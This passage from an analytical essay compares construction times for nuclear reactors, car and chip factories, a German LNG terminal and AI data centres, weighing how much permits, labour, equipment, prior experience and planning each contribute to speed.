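| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Japan | November 1992 | November 1996 | 4.0 |
| Zhangzhou 1 | China | October 2019 | January 2025 | 5.2 |
| Taishan 1 | China | November 2009 | December 2018 | 9.1 |
| Sanmen 1 | China | April 2009 | September 2018 | 9.4 |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | March 2013 | July 2023 | 10.4 |
| Vogtle 4 | United States | November 2013 | April 2024 | 10.4 |
| Shin Hanul 1 | South Korea | July 2012 | December 2022 | 10.4 |
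| Olkiluoto 3 | Finland | August 2005 | May 2023 | 17.7 |

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took less than 40% as long to build as either Vogtle reactor, even though it was the world's first reactor of its design. But its builders had been building reactors for decades, including others on the same site. They also assembled large sections in advance and lifted them in with a very large crane. Practice and equipment therefore explain some of the speed, as they did for the Liberty ships, and nobody can say how much planning contributed.

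South Korea now takes longer to build nuclear plants. Locatelli wrote in 2018 that the country consistently built its standard 1-gigawatt plant in five to six years. Shin Hanul 1, a larger and newer model, took about ten years, as long as the Vogtle reactors. The government elected in 2017 wanted to phase out nuclear power, and the finished plant had to wait for its operating licence. Even an experienced industry can evidently take that long when it loses official support.

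Construction times vary as much within China as between countries. Zhangzhou 1, which uses a Chinese design that the country had already built elsewhere, took 5.2 years. Sanmen 1 was the world's first AP1000, the American design also used at Vogtle, and it took almost twice as long. Locatelli cites the AP1000's reactor coolant pumps as an example of how suppliers can delay a project. Chinese builders had plenty of labour, government support and recent experience, but they still had to wait for parts that nobody had made before.

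The AP1000 also shows the limits of prefabrication. It was designed so that factories could make large parts of the plant as modules, and estimates in older studies put the schedule savings from modular power plants at close to 40%. But the supply of modules became a major source of delay at the first AP1000 projects. Locatelli thinks the savings may still appear on later units, once the factories have more practice.

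The early forecasts for Olkiluoto 3 and its French sister plant, Flamanville 3, were hard to justify even at the time. Their owners expected to build each in about five years, but France had just taken between 11 and 16 years to build each of its previous four reactors, which were smaller and built by a more experienced industry. Flamanville 3 first supplied power to the grid in December 2024, 17 years after construction started. The five-year forecast makes about 12 of those years look wasted, but the plant took only one to six years longer than the previous four reactors.

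### What comes from repeating a design

Learning from repetition may explain part of the fall in construction times across those four French reactors, but probably not all of it. By Locatelli's dates, the first took 16.4 years, and the next three took 14.8, 13.3 and 11.1. Their start dates were spread over seven years, but all four entered commercial operation within two years of each other. Something apparently held them all up until about 2000, and the later ones had not been waiting as long.

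Forsyth and colleagues cite a broader American estimate by the analyst Charles Komanoff, who found in 1981 that construction time fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. At that rate, a firm that took 98 months to build its first plant would not get down to 72 months until about its nineteenth. This improvement is too slow to explain the difference between Vogtle and Japan.

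Owners don't always use the gains from repetition to finish sooner. At Barakah, in the United Arab Emirates, a Korean-led group built four identical reactors. Locatelli reports that the fourth cost 20–25% less than the first, but the owner kept the same schedule for each because it wanted to open one reactor a year. Vogtle 4 was no faster than Vogtle 3, but it started only eight months later, so its builders had little time to apply what they had learned.

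Comparing the same design in different countries comes closer to isolating how well people organised the work. Sanmen 1 took about 10% less time than Vogtle 3, even though it started first and Vogtle's builders could learn from its problems. Taishan 1 took about half as long as Olkiluoto 3, which has the same European design, but the Chinese builders started four years later, after the Finnish project had exposed many of the difficulties, and they had a domestic industry that was building many other reactors. Both gaps therefore reflect differences in labour and experience as well as planning.

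## Fast and slow approvals: Shanghai, Wilhelmshaven and TSMC's chip plants

Reactors of the same design in different countries had different builders, so we can't use their construction times to separate the effect of good planning from that of local conditions. Tesla and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have each built similar factories in several countries, using their own planners and methods. Germany's first terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) allows another kind of comparison, because parliament changed the law just as work was starting. In all three cases, permission and labour explain much of the difference in speed, but so do existing designs and equipment. Some of the time spent on permits also depended on sequencing, since builders can often work while officials review their plans.

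### Tesla in Shanghai and near Berlin

Tesla agreed with Shanghai in July 2018 to build a car factory in the city's Lingang industrial zone. In November 2019 it announced a similar factory at Grünheide, near Berlin.

| | Shanghai | Grünheide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or announcement | July 2018 | November 2019 |
| Work on the site | December 2018 | February 2020 |
| First cars for customers | Around the end of 2019 | March 2022 |
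| 5,000 cars a week | By the end of 2020 | March 2023 |
| Months to first customer cars | About 18 | 28 |
| Months to 5,000 a week | Up to 29 | 40 |

Ramp-up took about a year at both factories, so Shanghai gained nearly all of its lead before the first delivery.

The Shanghai authorities kept the approvals short and let them overlap with other preparation. Tesla secured the land in October 2018. The public consultation on environmental effects opened on 24 October and was due to last ten working days, according to the encyclopedia article *Giga Shanghai*. European Union law requires at least 30 days. Site work was under way by December, a month before the official groundbreaking. Inspectors approved the first phase in August 2019 after seven months of construction, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase*.

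The best-known figure for the project is 168 working days from permits to finished plant, or just under eight months at five days a week, from Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. It excludes the ramp-up and the half-year between contract and construction mentioned in SHINE's *Tesla Gigafactory 3 construction begins in Shanghai*. By 3 January 2020 the factory had made just under 1,000 saleable cars, according to Tesla (2020). Tesla also said the factory could make over 3,000 a week, excluding battery packs, which the factory had only just begun to produce. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2020 Update* (2021) reports that output passed 5,000 a week during 2020, which matches the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's first-phase target of 250,000 cars a year.

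Ownership rules and bank loans both helped Tesla. Foreign carmakers had previously needed a Chinese partner to avoid a 25% import tax, and Tesla was the first to own a Chinese car plant outright, according to PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020). Chinese banks lent Tesla money for the land and later another $1.4 billion.

Tesla also had practice. The first production line in Shanghai was a simplified copy of its California line for the same car, where Tesla had struggled for about a year to reach 5,000 cars a week. Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* credits the pace in Shanghai to lessons from that launch. Tesla hasn't published the labour hours for construction, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speed came from extra crews or night shifts.

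In 2024 Tesla began a second plant in the same zone, to make large batteries for power grids. It produced its first battery in February 2025, nine months after Tesla acquired the land, compared with 12 months for the car factory (Lin-gang Special Area, *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation*). But Tesla had been using the zone's streamlined approvals service since December 2023 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead*, 2024), so the whole process took at least 14 months. Starting the paperwork before buying the land is a gain from planning, but it depends on officials being willing to process it.

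The state of Brandenburg issued the final permit for Tesla's Grünheide factory on 4 March 2022, more than two years after Tesla started clearing the site. Most of that time did not hold up the project, because German law lets a company start building early if approval is likely and it agrees to restore the site if refused. Tesla built nearly the whole factory under a series of these provisional approvals. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had hoped to start production in November or December 2021, so the final wait probably delayed production by three or four months.

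That is about a third of Shanghai's ten-month lead. The pandemic, a brief court order against felling trees and the need to get each provisional approval separately may account for much of the rest. Tesla also caused some of the delay by adding a battery-cell plant to its application in 2021, which required another public consultation.

### Wilhelmshaven's floating gas terminal

Germany had no LNG terminals when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, though companies had drawn up plans for several, including one at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea coast. The first gas reached the grid there less than ten months after the government decided to go ahead.

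| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2022 | Chancellor Olaf Scholz announces two LNG terminals |
| 5 May | Pile-driving for the pier begins |
| 19–20 May | Both chambers of parliament approve the LNG Acceleration Act |
| 1 June | The Act takes effect, and the energy company Uniper applies for its permit |
| 4 July | Official start of work on the terminal |
| 15 November | Opening of the finished pier |
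| 16 December | Uniper receives its permit |
| 21 December | First gas enters the grid |
| January 2023 | Regular deliveries begin |

According to Mondaq, the Act required officials to waive the environmental impact assessment for a floating terminal if faster approval was likely to help avert a gas shortage, and let them assume this condition was met for any terminal able to handle 5 billion cubic metres a year. VesselFinder reports that Wilhelmshaven was to handle up to 7.5 billion, about 8.5% of German demand. The waiver did not cover terminals on land. The Act also shortened the periods for public comment, simplified public contracting and sent lawsuits straight to the Federal Administrative Court.

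Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time* gives the construction time as 194 days. Counting back from the opening of the pier puts the start on 5 May, two weeks before parliament passed the Act, so officials had found a way to let the first piles go in under the old law.

Uniper received its permit five days before the first gas arrived. Because the review ran alongside construction, it added almost nothing to the project's duration. If a normal assessment had taken a year from the application and Uniper had waited for it, work on the terminal would have begun in June 2023 instead of July 2022, and the first gas would have arrived in November 2023, 11 months later than it did.

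The choice of a floating terminal probably saved more time than the Act did. LNG arrives at about −160°C, and a terminal has to store it and warm it back into gas. On land, this takes large insulated tanks and a processing plant. At Wilhelmshaven, a chartered ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, did both jobs. A Korean yard had finished the ship in 2018, so the most complicated part of the terminal already existed. The builders had to provide only a berth, connected to an existing pier, and a pipeline of about 26 kilometres. A company called TES was planning a terminal with eight storage tanks on land nearby. Although the Act listed that terminal as a priority, TES expected its first capacity only from 2025 onwards, according to LNG Prime's *TES*.

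Hiring a ship makes sense for one country in a hurry, but the world had only a few dozen of these ships in 2022. If every gas importer had tried this, most would have had to wait for a shipyard to build one. Speed also cost money, and the government set aside €2.5 billion to hire and run its floating terminals, according to Offshore Energy's *Germany's LNG acceleration law now includes TES Wilhelmshaven terminal*.

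Better planning probably also sped up the project, since the pier, the pipeline and the ship were all ready within a few weeks of one another. The size of that gain is hard to estimate because the same government also funded the project, gave it priority and changed the law.

Environmental groups objected to both the process and the terminal. The ship uses seawater to warm the gas, and treated the water with chlorine to stop mussels and barnacles growing in its pipes. The groups feared that discharging this water would harm marine life in the Jade estuary. The Staatliches Gewerbeaufsichtsamt Oldenburg's 118-page permit, *Immissionsschutzrechtliche Genehmigung* (2022), set conditions and limited how long the terminal could operate. Under the Act, LNG terminals can run until the end of 2043, which campaigners thought far too long for a country trying to stop using fossil fuels.

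Campaigners also argued that Germany no longer faced the shortage that justified the waivers. The Federal Administrative Court disagreed when Deutsche Umwelthilfe made an urgent application against a section of one terminal's pipeline, according to Aussiedlerbote's *No environmental impact assessment for LNG terminal*.

### TSMC in Taiwan, Japan and Arizona

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, nearly all of them in Taiwan. It has recently built plants in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and in Phoenix, Arizona.

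| Plant | Construction began | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18, first phase) | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | About 28 |
| Kumamoto, first plant | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| Phoenix, first plant | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 43 |
| Phoenix, second plant | By December 2022 | Second half of 2027 (target) | At least 55 |

The first Phoenix plant took about one and a half times as long as the Tainan plant. The two are fairly comparable, because Phoenix uses a refined version of the process that TSMC introduced at Tainan. If anything, Phoenix had the advantage of copying a process that already worked. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that Arizona had taken at least twice as long as Taiwan, according to Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025). Exyte, which builds chip plants, also gives a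 factor of two, with 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. It blames slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

Wei blamed permits, labour and suppliers. According to a news report quoted in Hot Air's *It's Still Hard to Build Things in the US* (2025), TSMC generally needs one permit from a central authority to build in Taiwan's industrial zones, but it needed thousands of approvals from four levels of government in Arizona. Local officials often had no rules for chip plants, so TSMC paid experts to help write them. Wei said this produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million. Half of the construction workers came from Texas. TSMC shipped sulphuric acid across the Pacific because American chemicals cost five times as much.

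The dates suggest that labour mattered more than permits at the first Phoenix plant. TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first chipmaking machines in December 2022, about 20 months after construction began. Kumamoto's building also took 20 months. The Phoenix building may not have been finished by then, but most of the extra time came afterwards. Phoenix needed almost two more years to reach volume production, compared with one year at Kumamoto. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production in Phoenix to 2025 for lack of skilled workers, and Fortune (2023) reported that it was bringing in specialists even though 12,000 people were already on the site every day.

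The plant started volume production in late 2024, the year TSMC (2022) had originally given, so TSMC had expected Arizona to be slow from the start. The plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

### How Kumamoto went up so quickly

TSMC began mass production at Kumamoto about three years after deciding to build there in the autumn of 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Begins Semiconductor Mass Production at Kumamoto Plant in Japan*. The first Phoenix plant took about four and a half years.

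Labour was the most obvious difference. Recruiters gathered 7,000 workers from all over Japan, paying ¥50,000 for jobs that usually paid ¥30,000 (Taipei Times, 2024). Construction ran day and night, and engineers then installed the machines in four shifts a day. TSMC could afford this partly because Japanese construction workers earned about $13 an hour, compared with $24 in Arizona.

Planning on the site was imperfect. In 2023 one worker kept turning up to find no work, which suggests that the contractor had hired more people than it could keep busy. The speed depended at least partly on having spare workers.

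Preparation before TSMC arrived also saved time. The town of Kikuyo had set aside the land in 2018 in case Sony, which had a factory there, wanted to expand. Sony became a shareholder in the new plant and helped with permits, water, electricity and engineers. The national government agreed to pay about half of the roughly $8 billion cost. Taiwan's industrial zones make similar preparations for every plant. Singapore offers chipmakers plots with roads and power already in place, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This preparation also takes time, but it happens before the period counted as the project's duration. Better public planning of this kind could shorten many buildouts, if governments can guess which sites companies will want.

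Kumamoto is also a less demanding plant because it makes older kinds of chip, and it may never reach the output TSMC first planned. In October 2026 the Japanese government approved a cut in planned monthly output from 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) to 45,000, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026).

The second Kumamoto plant has been much slower, even though the company, town and government are the same. TSMC originally expected to open it by the end of 2027. In February 2026 it decided to make more advanced chips there instead, and production is now due to start in December 2028.

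### The later Arizona plants

TSMC's later plants in Phoenix have so far not gone up faster than the first, even though TSMC had already helped to write the rules. This suggests that unfamiliar rules weren't the main problem. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC finished the structure of the second plant in 2025 but didn't plan to start moving in equipment until the last quarter of 2026.

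Demand seems to have determined how fast TSMC built its second Arizona plant. TSMC first planned to start production there in 2026, postponed it to 2028, and then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports. Since TSMC could speed up the plant when customers asked, it had not been building as fast as it could.

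At the third plant, TSMC started work within hours of receiving its permit in April 2025, according to Zafar's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. Having crews and machines ready saved some time, but the first chipmaking equipment isn't due until September 2027, 29 months after the permit. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC was preparing the site for a fourth plant by July 2026 and broke ground on a fifth on 4 December, without giving a production date. Phoenix's capacity may therefore grow quickly even if no single plant is built faster.

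### Construction times for 635 chip plants

VerWey compared 635 chip plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average plant took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 22 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
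| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

These gaps are much smaller than Wei's factor of two. The Americas took only 13% longer than Taiwan on average. But the United States' average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, which was 43% longer than Taiwan's 642 in that decade.

VerWey blames permits for part of the American slowdown, but the data are weak evidence for this. The count starts when construction does, so it leaves out the time companies spend getting permits before they break ground. Permits issued during construction could still cause delay, as Wei complained. But the United States also built only 22 new plants in the 2010s, down from 55 in the 1990s, while China went from 14 to 95. An industry that builds less often has fewer experienced crews and suppliers, which could slow construction even if the rules stayed the same. The averages also don't adjust for how complicated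 the plants were.

### How long environmental reviews take

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) is the American law most often blamed for delay. It requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they build, fund or approve it. If the effects are significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement that also compares the project with reasonable alternatives.

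| Final statements issued | Finished within two years | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 21% | 3.5 years |
| 2017–2020 | 27% | 3.1 years |
| 2021–2024 | 39% | 2.4 years |

These figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). By 2024 the median had fallen to 2.2 years. VerWey quotes an average of 4.5 years, which is higher because it covers 2010 to 2018, counts the time until the agency's final decision, and includes a few reviews that took more than a decade.

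About 99% of NEPA reviews are shorter than a full environmental impact statement. The middle level, an environmental assessment, took an average of 9.6 months for transport projects in 2021–2023. A private factory may not need a federal review at all, though CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned that subsidies for chipmakers could bring chip plants under NEPA. The first Phoenix plant was already under construction when Congress passed those subsidies in 2022, so a review triggered by them can't have delayed the start of work there.

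Air permits are a more likely obstacle for chip plants, because companies need them before they start construction. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a presidential council's finding that permitting can take 12 to 18 months for large plants. TSMC began construction in Phoenix about 11 months after announcing the project, so permits needed before groundbreaking delayed the start by less than a year.

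The European Commission once estimated that an environmental impact assessment in the European Union took about a year on average, although some took more than two. The European and American figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different kinds of project and are measured from different starting points.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Congress set deadlines for NEPA reviews of one year for an assessment and two years for a full statement. CATF's *NEPA insights* (2026) still gives those limits, with three years for extraordinarily complex cases. In 2025 Congress let developers pay a fee to halve the one-year and two-year deadlines. The same year, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a review should cover.

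In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to withdraw its NEPA regulations, as IFP's *How the White House Can Reform NEPA* (2025) describes. The Council issued new guidance to agencies that September, according to Holland & Knight's *Permitting Reform in Action*, and confirmed the repeal in January 2026. It is too early to measure the effect. Median times were already falling before 2025, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that the new rules had worked.

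The Environmental Protection Agency also announced in September 2025 that it would let companies build the non-polluting parts of a plant before they receive an air permit. This may help factories more than shorter reviews would, because it lets construction and permitting overlap.

A 2024 European Union law gives authorities 12 months to approve most factories for clean-energy equipment and 18 months for the largest, but the time the developer spends writing its environmental report doesn't count. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed faster assessments for other projects too.

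### Permit time on and off the critical path

A review's length is a poor guide to how much it delays a project. Suppose the small plant from the first section needs a 24-month review instead of a 5-month permit.

| Arrangement | Plant finished (month) | Delay caused by the review (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 17 | 0 |
| Everything waits for the review | 41 | 24 |
| Equipment ordered in time for the finished building | 39 | 22 |
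| Foundations and building also go up during the review | 29 | 12 |

In the last row, the owner starts the foundations in month 14, and the building and equipment are ready when the permit arrives in month 24. The review takes as long as before but causes only half the delay. Tesla did much the same at Grünheide.

Ordering early is a planning gain in any country, but building early counts as one only where the law already allows it, as in Germany. If a government has to change the law first, the time saved comes from permission rather than planning. Building early is also much riskier for the owner than ordering early, since a refusal could mean demolishing a finished building.

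Better planning can also shorten the review itself, because agencies often stop work while they wait for the developer. The Council on Environmental Quality lists pauses by applicants, changes to the project and gaps in funding among the reasons reviews take so long, but agencies haven't recorded the pauses consistently, so nobody knows how much time they account for. The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally defends regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

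### What the reviews protect

Chip plants show why governments review projects before construction. One plant may use about five million gallons of water a day, as well as toxic chemicals. In the 1970s and 1980s, solvents from electronics factories leaked into groundwater in Silicon Valley, and Santa Clara County still has more federal priority clean-up sites than any other American county. Kumamoto depends on its groundwater, so Sony and TSMC worked on replenishing it. The Grünheide factory stands partly in a protected drinking-water area. A review can get a plant moved or redesigned before it does damage, and it lets neighbours point out problems that the developer missed or would rather not pay to fix.

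Governments can sometimes save time without giving up that protection. Intel's Oregon plant had an air permit with a fixed limit on emissions. VerWey reports that Intel made 150–200 equipment and process changes under that permit without applying for new approvals, which saved hundreds of working days.

A rushed review can also delay a project overall if it leads to a lawsuit that takes longer than the time saved. The R Street Institute (2021) found that American agencies with short NEPA reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits, and that agencies which spent longer on their reviews tended to win more often in court. These are only correlations, and the Forest Service may handle more controversial projects.

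## AI data centres, 2024 to 2026

Companies building AI data centres have far more money than most chipmakers or gas importers, and delays cost them a great deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the hardware loses its value evenly over five years, each gigawatt left idle for lack of electricity loses $500 million a month.

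The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and projects a 75% increase in 2026. But the agency's central projection for data centres' electricity use in 2030 stayed close to the previous year's, because equipment, chips and grid connections were all scarce. More money and better management can't quickly fix those shortages.

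### From cleared land to first power

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (updated November 2026). GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) uses Epoch's database to give a wider range, from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Ordinary new factories take about two years, so data centres are not unusually quick to build by industrial standards, though they are much bigger.

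Epoch AI measures construction time from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction to the first sign that the site is drawing power for its computers. Where no such sign is visible, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is missing. This excludes time spent finding a site and applying for a grid connection. The measurement also ends when part of the site is operating, which may be long before the rest is. At a planned 1.4-gigawatt site near Detroit, builders were working on the first foundations in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* projects completion in the last quarter of 2028.

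Many projects are late. The research firm Sightline Climate found in February 2026 that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Since a typical build takes 12 to 18 months, most of that capacity could not open on time. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) reported the same 11 gigawatts from a firm called Currence, along with about 5 gigawatts under construction. The figures match so closely that they should probably count as one estimate.

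An unstarted project is evidence of an optimistic announcement, not of slow building. A more useful example is QTS, a developer that, unusually, publishes the status of its projects. It was still building about a quarter of a nearly 5-gigawatt pipeline that it had promised to finish by the end of 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. SynMax, a satellite-imagery company, estimated that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late. The companies deny this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

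### Colossus in 122 days

The best-known fast build is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. In September 2024 Musk announced that it was running 100,000 Nvidia chips and had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the supplier Introl, says other builders had quoted 18 to 24 months, which makes the saving 14 to 20 months.

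The start date is unclear. Counting back 122 days from the weekend before Musk's announcement gives the beginning of May, but Fortune reported that xAI did not select the site until June.

xAI did not have to put up a building. It took over a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. Epoch allows 150 days for fitting out a new data centre once the roof is on, and xAI started with a roof. Compared with that allowance, Colossus was 28 days faster, or about 19%. The comparison is rough, because Epoch's figure is a default assumption and a new site can install some of its power and cooling equipment before the roof is finished.

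The factory came with only 15 megawatts of power, a small fraction of what the chips needed. xAI brought in gas turbines to make up the difference while it waited for grid power. By April 2025, aerial images showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*. xAI also paid for its own substations, at $24 million each. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, reports that this cut construction time from the local utility's 12–18 months to 97 days. At a loss of $500 million per gigawatt each month, bringing 300 megawatts into use a week sooner would save more than the cost of one substation.

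xAI ran the turbines without permits, on the grounds that they were portable. The county health department said it regulated gas generators only if they stayed in the same place for more than 364 days. Environmental groups objected, and the Southern Environmental Law Center published photographs of the turbines. In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway*. By then xAI had been running the data centre for most of a year, and neighbours had been exposed to the turbines' emissions.

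xAI also needed 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips within a few months, and two large server makers, Dell and Supermicro, worked on the project. If Nvidia couldn't increase its output that quickly, those chips would otherwise have gone to other customers. Colossus was in this respect a favoured project like the *Robert E. Peary*. Even xAI had to wait for some chips, since Musk's plan to double the site's computing power depended on obtaining 50,000 of a newer model.

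| What xAI did | What it avoided | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Reused a factory | Putting up a new building | A building that already existed |
| Ran gas turbines on the site | Waiting for full grid power | Extra equipment and lenient permitting |
| Paid for its own substations | 9–15 months of the utility's schedule | Spending more to finish sooner |
| Fitted out the building quickly | Perhaps one month | Planning, extra labour or both |

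The savings in the table can't be added together, because the work ran in parallel. If all 28 days of faster fitting-out came from planning, they would account for only 5–7% of the total saving. That share is probably too low, since somebody had to think to look for an empty factory and then make sure the turbines, chips and cooling equipment arrived together. But without the factory, the turbines and the county's tolerance, no planner could have come close to 122 days.

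### What the expansions took

xAI doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips in roughly another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Practice may have helped, and the building and some of the power supply were already there.

xAI's next site, Colossus 2, reached 200 megawatts in six months, compared with around 15 months for large sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. xAI used much the same methods again. It bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. xAI was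 already running 27 temporary turbines that the permit didn't cover.

By then the Colossus cluster occupied three reused buildings with 770,000 chips, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Epoch still ranked Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. A single company can use the method more than once, but it depends on large empty buildings near gas pipelines and on officials who will let the turbines run before deciding on permits.

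### Gas turbines in Abilene, grid power in New Carlisle

Two sites built on open land better show how quickly developers can build without an old factory to start from. In September 2024 the developer Crusoe began building two data centre buildings in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate programme. Thousands of people worked around the clock, and the buildings were operating 12 months later. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest timeline the firm has measured.

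Crusoe started the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they were still not online 15 months later, in June 2026. Repeating the job on the same site had not made Crusoe faster. During the first winter, power and cooling faults also took the site offline for days at a time.

Abilene relies partly on its own gas turbines, because its developers expected the grid to be too slow. Around the same time, Amazon began a grid-powered site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon finished the first 500 megawatts in June 2025 and passed a gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. The comparison suggests that a developer can lose more time building a power plant than it saves by not waiting for a grid connection, though Amazon may have found a place where the grid had spare capacity. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its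 sites at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, about twice the usual cost of a powered building without chips.

### Waiting for equipment

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the main bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging. Data centre developers depend on other organisations to provide all of these.

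| Equipment | Wait | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | About 50 weeks | 2021 |
| Large power transformers | 120 weeks | 2024 |
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks | Mid-2025 |
| Large power transformers | 2–3 years | 2026 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | Mid-2025 |
| Gas turbines | 3–5 years | 2026 |
| High-end memory | 1–2 years | 2026 |

The transformer figures up to 2025 come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* and *Making the connection* (2025). The wait for transformers fell by ten weeks in the second quarter of 2025, so it may have stopped growing, but it hasn't fallen much since. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) found that waits in March 2026 were still well over 24 months in most major markets, and up to 48 months for some specialised units. Switchgear, the equipment that switches and protects circuits, is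 easier to get.

Estimates of the wait for gas turbines vary more. In August 2026, EUCI, an energy-industry training company, reported a wait of about three years. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary, gives the IEA's figure as five years, and Cleanview mentions waits of up to seven years for the turbines used in large power stations. Turbine size and manufacturer probably explain some of the difference. The memory shortage is more recent, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

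Higher prices have not cleared these queues. Power Magazine reports that power transformer prices rose 77% between 2019 and 2025, yet Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply would fall 30% short of demand in 2025. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, but one late part can stop the whole project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Developers would therefore pay very high prices for a transformer, so a higher price mostly determines who gets one.

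Good planning can keep a long equipment wait from delaying a project. With a 128-week lead time and 18 months of construction, a developer has to order the transformer almost a year before breaking ground. A company can do that if it knows what it will build and roughly where, but if it later changes the site, the transformer may be the wrong voltage.

Skilled labour is also short, though the evidence is thin. Industry executives told Ars Technica that they lacked electricians, pipe fitters and other skilled workers, according to Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss* (2026). They gave no figure for the shortage, and they have a reason to blame something other than their own management. But a shortage is plausible, because an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, longer than the whole boom so far. In the short run, a developer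 can get more electrical work done only by paying overtime or hiring electricians away from other sites. Better scheduling could help by reducing the time electricians spend waiting for parts.

### Waiting for the grid

New data centres in parts of the United States wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. Cleanview reports that the wait in Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, grew from two years to as many as seven.

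Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the most complete figures on grid connection times, but they cover power plants rather than data centres. According to the American Public Power Association, the median power project in 2025 took well over three years from its connection request to a signed agreement, and over five to start operating. Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) likewise puts the median time in the queue in 2025 at 60 months. These delays affect data centres indirectly, by limiting the power that utilities can promise them.

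Requests that never lead to anything make the queues longer. Of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Data centres are probably similar, since a developer can apply in several places and build in one. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) reports that Oncor, a Texas utility, had requests from large customers for over 180 gigawatts in its queue in May 2026. The paper suggests making applicants disclose similar requests elsewhere and studying requests in groups. Both changes would save time for every serious applicant without any new equipment, so the gains would come from planning alone.

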